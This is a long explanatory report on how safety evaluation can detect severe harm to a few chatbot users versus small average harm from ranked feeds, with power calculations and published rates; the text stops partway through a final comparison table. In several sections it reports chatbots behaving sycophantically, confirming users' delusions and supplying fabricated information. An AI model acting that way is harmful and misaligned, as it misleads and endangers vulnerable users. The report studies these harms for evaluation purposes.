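# Severe harm to a few chatbot users and small average harm from ranked feeds: what safety evaluation can detect

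## Ranked feeds, chatbots and two ways harm can be spread

A ranked feed is a stream of posts or videos that an algorithm selects and orders separately for each user, as on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. A chatbot is a conversational AI system built on a language model, either a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a companion app such as Replika. Nearly 5 billion people use social media (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*), and ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in 2025.

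Critics accuse both ranked feeds and chatbots of damaging mental health, but they describe harm that is spread differently across users. Complaints about chatbots mostly concern a small number of people who came to severe harm, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode. Studies of feeds mostly report small changes in mood or political attitudes, averaged over large groups. Evaluators have to know which pattern to look for, because a method that suits one can miss the other completely.

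### How a ranked feed works

Early social networks showed people posts from the accounts they followed, roughly newest first. Twitter, now X, introduced its ranked feed in 2016. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the logic that most platforms now share. For each available post, the system estimates how likely the user is to engage with it, then puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. Engagement means an immediate action, such as a like, a comment or another minute of watching. Companies use it as a proxy for outcomes they care about more, such as whether the user comes back next month, which nobody can trace to a single post.

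X has published much of its code, so its feed is a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. A machine-learning model predicts how the user will react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or labelled unsafe. The final stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

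The system scores each post by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adding the results, then ranks posts by score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the weights from X's 2023 release as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking one post, a 3% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying, so it scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.135 = 0.265. A second post, with chances of 4%, 1% and 2.5%, scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.3375, or about 0.37. The second post ranks higher, although the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it. In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the scores would become 0.18 and 0.155, and the first post would rank higher.

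In its own description of a later version, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. None of the fifteen measures how the user feels an hour later.

Facebook (2021) said it had to rank more than 1,000 posts per user per day for more than 2 billion people. The individual predictions are poor, since Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends. He argues that the power of these systems lies in their aggregate effect. Changing one ranking weight alters what a whole population sees first, though it probably has very little effect on most people's day.

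### How a chatbot differs

A feed arranges material that other people made, while a chatbot writes new answers for one person and responds to each reply, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* how the harm can begin with training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it using human ratings of its answers. People like to hear that they are right, so the ratings can push the model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports a March 2026 study in *Science* which found that 11 models endorsed a user's position 49% more often than a human would.

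The model also adapts within a conversation without retraining, because everything the user has said so far is part of the input for its next answer. A user can therefore state a false belief, read it back in the chatbot's words as if it came from an independent source, and state it more firmly in the next message. Dohnány and colleagues simulated this in 300 conversations of ten turns, in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the simulation is evidence of how the model responds but provides little evidence of how a person would.

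The same researchers expect the loop to be more dangerous for some people than others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people have fewer friends to check an idea with. A vulnerable user here is one whose age, isolation, illness or current crisis makes severe harm more likely.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares ranked feeds with chatbots. A feed uses clicks, follows and the time a user spends on a post. A chatbot's data include what the user says about worries, plans and relationships, and the chatbot can ask for more. It can also answer a specific objection, whereas a feed can only choose a different post. If the provider has switched on memory, details from one session can shape the next. Many people can inspect a public post, but a tailored chatbot exchange is visible mainly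 to the user and the provider. Li and colleagues present the tighter feedback loop between chatbot and user as a hypothesis about design, and do not claim to have measured a difference in harm.

### Two cases in one million users

Tail harm is severe harm to a small share of users while most are unaffected. An average shift is a change in the mean of an outcome, such as mood, across a whole population. A hypothetical population shows how much the two can differ.

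Suppose one million people use a system and each has a mood score. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the scores differ from person to person. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the mean and about 95% within two. On a scale with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, a fall of 0.05 SD is half a point and a fall of 3 SD is 30 points.

In case A, the mood of all 1,000,000 users falls by 0.05 SD. In case B, mood falls by 3 SD for one user in 10,000, or 100 people, and doesn't change for anyone else, so the mean falls by 100 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0003 SD.

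| | Case A: average shift | Case B: tail harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Fall for each affected user | 0.05 SD | 3 SD |
| Fall in the population mean | 0.05 SD | 0.0003 SD |
| New position of an affected user who began at the average | 48th percentile | lowest 0.14% |
| Users newly below a line 2 SD under the old mean | about 2,800 | about 80 |

Nobody in case A would notice a half-point change in mood. In case B, a person of ordinary mood ends up with a lower mood than almost everyone else in the population, but the mean barely changes.

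The bottom row is less intuitive. If clinicians treat 2 SD below the mean as a cause for concern, case A pushes far more people across that line than case B does, because many users are already just above it and a slight fall is enough. The 2,800 people who cross it in case A have each fallen by half a point, while the 80 in case B have each fallen by 30. (The figure of 80 is based on the 100 being a random sample of the population. If they were already unwell, more of them would have started below the line, and they would end up lower still.) A count of people under a threshold therefore mixes the two kinds of harm, so an evaluator needs to know how far each person moved as well as where they ended up.

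### Base rates, denominators and control groups

About 22,750 of the million users are below that line before the system has any effect. This is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is without the system's effect. Depression, psychosis and suicide occur in every large population, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who experience them, whether or not the product contributes.

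Low base rates also make detection hard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000. In the toy population, a test that catches 99% of the 100 harmed users and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

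A rate also depends on its denominator, which may be users, patients, conversations or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of that week's messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Applied to the toy population, the user figure gives 700 people a week. It doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot made worse, since some would have shown the same signs anyway.

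To separate the effect of a system from the base rate, researchers need a control group of similar people who do not get the treatment under study. Random assignment is the safest way to make the groups similar. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) describes a hypothetical trial in which researchers recruit teenagers who have used social media daily for two years and randomly assign them to stop or continue. After three weeks, the researchers compare the two groups' mean scores for depressive feelings. Illness, loneliness and family trouble should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce suggests that quitting caused it.

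A comparison without random assignment is much weaker evidence. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* covers two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, one of them a four-week trial with 981 people, which found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier. Perhaps the chatbot isolated them, or perhaps lonely people talk to chatbots more. The researchers did not randomize how much each person used it, so we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right. Li and colleagues report that the conditions the trial did randomize, such as the type of conversation, had no significant effect on the outcomes.

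Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but averaging can still hide severe harm to a few users. In case B, a trial that reports only the difference between two means would have to detect a difference of 0.0003 SD, and a random sample of 1,000 users would most likely include none of the 100 people harmed.

### What safety evaluation covers

Safety evaluation includes tests before release, monitoring after release, and research by outsiders.

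Tests before release examine how a system behaves in situations the testers construct. For chatbots, these are often conversations with simulated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compares simulated users who have a mental-health vulnerability with a psychologically healthy adult control. The chatbots behaved worse with the vulnerable users, and worst with those whose profiles involved psychosis or mania. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations and scored 92% of the answers as compliant with its guidelines, up from 27% for the previous version. It chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the remaining 8% does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

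Monitoring after release covers real traffic and users, and is the source of OpenAI's weekly rates. Feed companies can also experiment on live users. For instance, they can withhold a new feature from a random set of users, called a holdout group, and compare that group with everyone else.

Outside research ranges from clinical case reports to trials and code audits, and it depends heavily on access. Bekavac and Mayer could read the code X released in 2025, but they found 13 places where the running code relied on something the company had left out, such as the values of the ranking weights. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks, including those to public health and to minors. It also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data to study such risks.

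### The contrast, and the main doubt about it

The evidence seems to suggest that chatbot harm is concentrated in a few people, while feed harm is spread thinly over many. This is somewhat plausible given how the systems work. A private conversation that adapts to one person's delusion could do that person great damage without affecting the next user, whereas a ranking rule applies to all users at once.

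Much of the evidence on severe chatbot harm starts from people who were already in trouble. In lawsuits, parents allege that a chatbot contributed to the death of a son or daughter. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand, of which 102 describe delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes conversations that users submitted, a sample it describes as not representative. Collections like these can show that severe harm occurs alongside chatbot use and what it looks like. They can't show how common it is, because they don't count all the users from whom the cases came, and they include almost nobody whose mood declined only slightly.

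Research on feeds relies on surveys and trials that report averages. Joseph Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behavior, explained in The Conversation in 2021 how an average can hide harm. If Instagram made a contented majority feel slightly better and a depressed minority much worse, the average might hardly change, and a study that reported it would find little wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup, and that people notice a vivid incident more readily than a slow change.

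Suppose feeds and chatbots did the same harm, that of cases A and B combined. Researchers who collected reports about chatbots would find some of the 100 people in crisis but miss the small fall in everyone else's mood. Researchers who compared mean moods among feed users would find the small fall if their sample were large enough, but they would miss the 100. The published record would look much as it does today. To learn whether the two differ in the harm they do or only in how they have been studied, researchers have to measure the average effects of chatbots and look for severe individual harm from feeds.

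## Calculating what a study can detect

A researcher looking for both kinds of harm in one system has to work out how many people each search requires. That number depends on statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The 5% level means that if a system had no effect, only 5% of studies would produce a "significant" result. A study with 30% power will miss a real effect 70% of the time, so finding nothing is very weak evidence of safety.

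### Differences between means

Suppose researchers compare mood in two groups of *n* people. Even if the system does nothing, the two means will differ slightly, because of who happened to land in each group. The typical size of this chance gap, called the standard error, is √(2/*n*) SD. An observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. A true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since chance shrinks the observed gap as often as it enlarges it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* solves this for *n*:

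people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The number of people needed per group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations (SD). Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, rounded 15.7 up to 16 and urged statisticians to memorize the result. In case A of the toy population, where everyone's mood falls by 0.05 SD, the rule gives 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed, so detecting a shift of 0.025 SD would take about 25,000 people per group.

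Researchers can manage with fewer people than the formula gives if they measure mood before the study as well as after it. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of people needed. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and surveyed them up to five times. They had planned to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but found that loneliness fell by only 0.10 SD. A single comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of 0.10 SD about a quarter of the time. The repeated surveys raised that chance, but the p-value of 0.028 still implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

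### Differences between rates of a rare event

Severe harm is usually a yes-or-no outcome, such as a hospital admission for psychosis. Lehr's rule also works for these if *p* is the average of the two groups' rates:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (difference in rates)²

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would have a psychotic episode during the study anyway, and the system raises this to 2 in 10,000. The average rate is then 0.00015 and the difference is 0.0001, so the study needs about 235,000 people per group.

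A trial of that size should produce about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Almost all the information comes from those 70 or so people, but researchers must enroll the other 470,000 because nobody knows in advance who will be affected. Detecting a doubling of a rare outcome takes about 70 cases, whatever the base rate. The number of severe events recorded in a study of severe harm is therefore a better guide to what it can detect than the number of participants. Smaller increases are much harder to detect. Researchers would need about 16.5 million people per group to detect a rise of one-tenth, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000.

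### What it means to see no events

Small studies often record no severe events. If a harm affects a share *p* of people, the chance that all *n* participants escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said that it holds for more than 30 patients.

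With no events among 1,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That is 30 times the rate of harm in case B, and would amount to 2.1 million people among 700 million weekly users. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 50 of the 1,000 participants were under 18, the true rate among minors could be as high as 6%.

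This is an upper limit, so it shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of how often the harm happens. It is also valid only if the researchers would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A trial that measures only loneliness will not detect delusions, however many people take part.

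The table applies all three rules to studies of different sizes.

| People per group | Smallest shift in the mean it can detect | Rarest outcome whose doubling it can detect | Highest rate still possible after no events in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.23 SD | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 SD | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.013 SD | 0.024% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 SD | 0.0024% | 0.0003% |

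A trial with 10,000 people per group could easily detect the shift in case A, but it would probably miss a doubling of any outcome that normally affects fewer than 1 person in 430.

### Why averages are the wrong instrument for tail harm

Case B lowers the population mean by 0.0003 SD. To detect that, researchers would need 15.7 ÷ 0.0003², or about 174 million people per group, which for both groups together is about the population of the United States. Even then the result would be hard to trust, because a slight difference between the groups in who answered the final survey could easily move the means by more than 0.0003 SD.

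A study can detect case B with far fewer people if it counts severe declines instead of measuring average mood. If 1 person in 10,000 would have such a decline anyway, case B doubles the rate, and 235,000 people per group are enough to detect the increase, about 1/740 of the number needed to detect the change in the mean. An evaluator worried about tail harm should therefore define the severe event before the study begins and count how often it happens. A precise null result on average mood gives almost no information about case B.

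But 235,000 per group is still far more than researchers can usually recruit. The Facebook deactivation trial, which paid people to leave the platform before the 2020 US election, analyzed 19,857 users in total. Researchers who can't recruit hundreds of thousands have to change whom they study or what they measure.

### Recruiting people at high risk

Suppose all the psychotic episodes in the earlier example, including those that would have happened without the system, occur among 1% of users. Among those users, 1% have an episode without the system and 2% with it. A trial that recruits only these users needs about 2,300 people per group, roughly a hundredth of the original number.

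Drug researchers call this enrichment. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance from the US drug regulator, compares a treatment that cuts deaths from 10% to 5% with one that cuts them from 1% to 0.5%. Both halve the risk, but by Lehr's rule, detecting the first effect takes about 440 patients per group and detecting the second takes about 4,700. Researchers can also select people who are likely to respond more strongly to the treatment. Selecting people with a history of psychosis might do both in a chatbot trial, since they are more likely to have an episode anyway and perhaps more likely to have one because of the chatbot. The FDA says that similar strategies can be used to assess safety, and that the main concern is whether the results apply to people outside the selected group.

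Enrichment only works if researchers know beforehand who is at risk. If 1% of users are at risk, finding 4,600 of them means screening about 460,000 people. That is nearly as many as the unselected trial would have enrolled, although a short questionnaire costs much less than months of follow-up. The questionnaire also has to pick out the right people. AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation* covers a meta-analysis of 71 studies and 4.7 million people. About 2% of patients with suicidal thoughts died by suicide, and about 60% of the people who died by suicide had denied having such thoughts. Formal risk scales do somewhat better. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, by Carter, Milner and colleagues, pooled studies of these scales and found that 5.5% of people rated high risk died by suicide.

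A prediction that is wrong 94% of the time is a poor guide for a doctor, but it may be good enough for a trial, which only needs a group with a raised rate. A bigger problem is that a trial that recruits people who express suicidal thoughts leaves out most of those who deny having them. If a chatbot harms those people in a different way, the trial won't detect it.

The enriched trial also raises an ethical problem. If it goes as planned, about 70 participants will have psychotic episodes, and the system will cause about 23 of those episodes. No ethics committee should let researchers assign people with a history of psychosis to a product that they suspect of causing it. Researchers can instead ask existing users to stop using the product, or compare the current version with one they expect to be safer. In either design, they will have to help participants who are getting worse, and if the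 help works, it will prevent the episodes that the study is meant to count.

### Using a milder outcome as a proxy

Researchers can also measure more common outcomes that tend to come before severe harm, such as suicidal thoughts, loneliness or mild paranoia. If a system doubles an outcome that normally affects 5% of people, a trial needs only about 440 people per group to detect the increase.

A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the injury it stands for. More severe suicidal thoughts predict later non-fatal attempts, so measuring them has some value. But a chatbot that made people more willing to admit to suicidal thoughts would raise the measured rate, and it might prevent deaths by leading some of them to get help. A chatbot could also draw someone into a delusion without making them feel lonely first. Even mild outcomes don't always change together. Zhao and colleagues found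 that giving up AI reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

A proxy is more convincing if earlier research shows that changing it also changes the rate of injury. A correlation between the two is not enough, because the same illness may cause both.

### Comparing the whole distribution

Researchers can also use the same outcome but compare more than the means. They rank the people in each group from lowest mood to highest and compare those at the same position, such as 5% of the way up. The difference in mood is a quantile treatment effect. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes it as a systematic way to uncover effects concentrated in the tails of a distribution.

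It would reveal a harm that pushed the unhappiest tenth of users down by half an SD. Case B is much harder to detect. The number of people more than 3 SD below the old mean rises from 1,350 per million to about 1,400, and a trial would need around 8.7 million people per group to detect the increase, because most of the people at that level were already there. It is better to measure everyone twice and count the people who have declined a lot, as in the earlier calculation.

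A comparison of distributions also can't show which individuals changed. Two users' mood scores might be 40 and 60 both with and without a feed, either because the feed did nothing or because it raised one user's score by 20 points and lowered the other's by 20. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the feed at the same moment.

Researchers must assume rank invariance to read a quantile effect as a change in individuals. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) defines this as each person keeping the same rank in the population with and without the treatment. Case B violates this assumption because a person of ordinary mood drops below almost everyone else. When the assumption fails, quantile differences tend to understate how far individuals moved.

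Still, the data do limit the share of people a treatment could have harmed, and *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on that share. Suppose 10% of the control group and 12% of the treated group are depressed. The treatment may have made 2% of people depressed and helped nobody. At the other extreme, it could have made 12% depressed and cured the 10% who would have been depressed without it. The share harmed is therefore between 2% and 12%. Information about the participants, such as age or medical history, can narrow the range.

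The range is much narrower for rare events. If the rates are 1 and 2 in 10,000, the system harmed between 1 and 2 people in 10,000. This is another reason to count severe events directly. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests for how large the effects are among the people most affected. These tests can't help if the sample includes none of those people.

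### Users who influence one another

The sample-size rules assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. On a social network it often does, which statisticians call interference. A teenager who quits Instagram for a trial still has friends who use it. Felton describes how this could hide a benefit of quitting. Her friends may still show her posts, their anxiety may spread to her, and she may be left out if they arrange their social lives online. Much of the public debate is about the effect of a whole generation joining, which a trial of one person quitting doesn't measure.

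The difference can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. This produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through those users' friends, so comparing only individuals would have found less than a fifth of the total effect. For social media, they expect such comparisons to mostly give estimates that are too small, though the estimates can also be too large. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), which describes Facebook's system for such experiments, gives the example of a test that draws delivery drivers away from the control group and so exaggerates the benefit to the treated group. Facebook found substantial interference in a number of its experiments.

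Users sometimes see the difference between quitting alone and quitting together. The Hamilton Project reports that US college students who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 to keep it for four weeks, but would pay $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included.

Recruiting more individuals doesn't remove interference, but randomizing whole groups can reduce it. *The IRL Trial* (ISRCTN, 2026) describes a plan to do this with 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, UK. Researchers will randomly assign 30 to 36 school year groups either to an app that limits social media to an hour a day or to one that only records use. Pupils will still have friends in other year groups, so some interference will remain.

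Randomising whole year groups lowers power because pupils in the same year group resemble one another, so each adds less new information. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, 4,500 pupils in 36 groups provide about as much information as 1,300 independent pupils. The smallest effect the trial could detect rises from about 0.08 SD to 0.16 SD, before any adjustment for baseline scores.

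Interference may be weaker for chatbots because conversations with them are private, but it could still matter. Some people who gave up AI for a study by Zhao and colleagues said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If the people they asked had all been relying on chatbots too, they might have been less used to such requests.

### Effects slower than the study

A study can miss an effect that takes longer to appear than the study lasts, however large its sample. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short withdrawal trials to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. The users would remain almost as fluent as before, and a careless researcher might conclude that the app had taught them nothing. A habit of comparing oneself with others, or a delusion that has become part of someone's life, could also outlast a short break from the feed or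 chatbot that caused it.

In a field experiment on X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one changed, while people who switched the other way did not. Joining and quitting are therefore different treatments, and a trial of one can't measure the effect of the other. Researchers tend to study quitting because people who have never used social media are hard to find, and exposing them to something that might do harm is hard to justify.

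There are hints that chatbots also have slow effects. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more when people stopped using ChatGPT if they had had an account for longer. Differences in how competent and autonomous participants felt were not significant at the end of the two weeks, but appeared two weeks later.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who completed the first survey, 439 completed the second. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the 743 people who left. If the people who became most unwell were the least likely to answer, the study would miss the cases that matter most for detecting severe harm.

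### People who never enroll

A trial also can't measure harm to people who refuse to take part. In the Facebook study reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), Meta invited 10.6 million users, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis, about 1 in 530 of those invited. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's regular users in race, education, political party and use of the platform, but they warn that participants may still differ from those users in ways that nobody recorded.

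Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only people who were willing to stop using it for $40 a week. Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious and in love with them would probably refuse. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey.

Selective enrollment may only distort the estimate of an average shift, but it can remove tail harm from the data entirely. If everyone whom a chatbot would severely harm declined to join, a trial could follow one million users and record no cases. Applying the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million, even though the true rate among all users might be 100 in a million.

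## Estimating how often chatbot users come to severe harm, and who they are

Trials are a poor way to find severe harm from chatbots, because they are usually too small and the people most at risk may never join. Researchers have instead searched existing records, such as conversation logs and psychiatric notes. The most quoted percentages come from four of these searches and range from 0.013% to 0.15%. Each search counted a different event, in a different group of people or conversations, over a different period, and none of the percentages is the share of users whom a chatbot has seriously harmed.

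### Rates per user

The figures OpenAI published in October 2025 are rates per user per week. Besides the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, for instance at the expense of their relationships or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Because some users show more than one of these signs, the share who show at least one is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

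These figures include people whose distress has nothing to do with ChatGPT and leave out some people it may have harmed. Someone whom ChatGPT has talked into a single false belief may not be counted in the 0.07%, because OpenAI began with psychosis and mania and treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal. A user who becomes more suicidal after talking to the chatbot but stops mentioning suicidal thoughts would also be missing.

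A figure is hard to interpret unless we know how common the same distress is elsewhere. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, cite a 2023 US government survey in which 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide. The survey and OpenAI's estimate cover different people and periods, but the gap suggests that many people with suicidal thoughts don't express them to ChatGPT in a given week.

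OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

OpenAI also did not report how many users show signs in more than one week, so its weekly rate cannot be converted into a yearly one. The yearly figure would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. For 800 million users, that is a range of 560,000 to 29 million people.

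### Rates per conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what the chatbot did as well as how the user seemed. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers were looking for "disempowerment", which covers more than mental illness. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it leads the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly rated the potential for each of these outcomes, from none to severe. They rated the potential for reality distortion (false beliefs) as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief, such as belief in a government plot, or supplied fabricated information. A conversation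 could therefore be rated severe because of an invented fact, even if the user was mentally well.

One version of Claude discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. In the second, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is good agreement for most purposes, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, and moderate cases are more common. If the model often rated moderate conversations as severe, the estimated rate of severe cases would be too high.

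The model found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. About 1 in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, meaning an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety. The researchers multiplied these rates by a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, which gives 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and roughly 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

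The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, about 720, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. These are not a subset of the 1,140, because this search covered conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. Some users believed that intelligence agencies were watching them, and some that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money. Another category made up 0.018% of conversations, and in these the user had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it.

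Of the rates in the four searches, 0.048% is the closest to a measure of observed harm, although much of that harm is much less severe than psychosis or suicide. Sharma and colleagues regard it as a lower bound because people seldom return to a conversation to report what they did next. But it could also be too high, because the model would produce the whole 0.048% by wrongly flagging just 1 conversation in 2,000.

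The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for healthcare and wellness, and about the same for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall average therefore depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. A companion app that ran the same model would probably have a higher rate because its users don't use it for software development.

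Potential for distortion was higher among more vulnerable users, and it more often became actual distortion. Strong attachment to Claude and deference to it as an authority were most closely linked to actual distortion. This fits the view that harm falls mainly on vulnerable users, but the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, and a dramatic conversation may have scored high on both for that reason alone.

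The researchers also analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would notice the conversations that led to regret, but it would count users who had adopted false beliefs as satisfied.

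In these rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. The models may have become worse, more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The data can't separate these explanations.

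### Rates per patient

Unlike conversation logs, hospital records cover people whom clinicians have examined. Researchers searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They found "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 misspellings of the two in 181 of 10.7 million notes, covering 126 patients.

Two assessors read the 181 notes and judged that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that may have harmed their mental health. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The others had problems such as mania or obsessive checking, each affecting fewer than five patients.

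The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to learn about their illness or feel less lonely. The notes probably miss more of these uses than harmful ones, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record a delusion about ChatGPT than a pleasant conversation with it. The Danish researchers say that nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots and that their results can't provide a rate of harm.

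A larger US search, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), studied "AI psychosis," an informal label rather than a diagnosis for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. The researchers looked for notes that mentioned AI in the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The records were dated December 2022 to April 2026. After the researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and removed irrelevant matches, 73 patients remained.

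They classified 28 of the 73 as having AI psychosis, which is 0.013% of the 215,712. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. Including the second group would double the rate.

The researchers also judged the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. In 18, they judged that it had amplified existing symptoms, and in only three that it had triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person. In six others, the AI had become the object of the delusion, and one case fitted none of their categories. The two raters agreed on 83% of these judgments, and a third person settled the rest. They relied on clinical notes, which rarely establish whether a chatbot caused a patient's symptoms.

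### Why these percentages can't be compared

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users | 1 week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | Claude conversations | 8 days | 0.076% |
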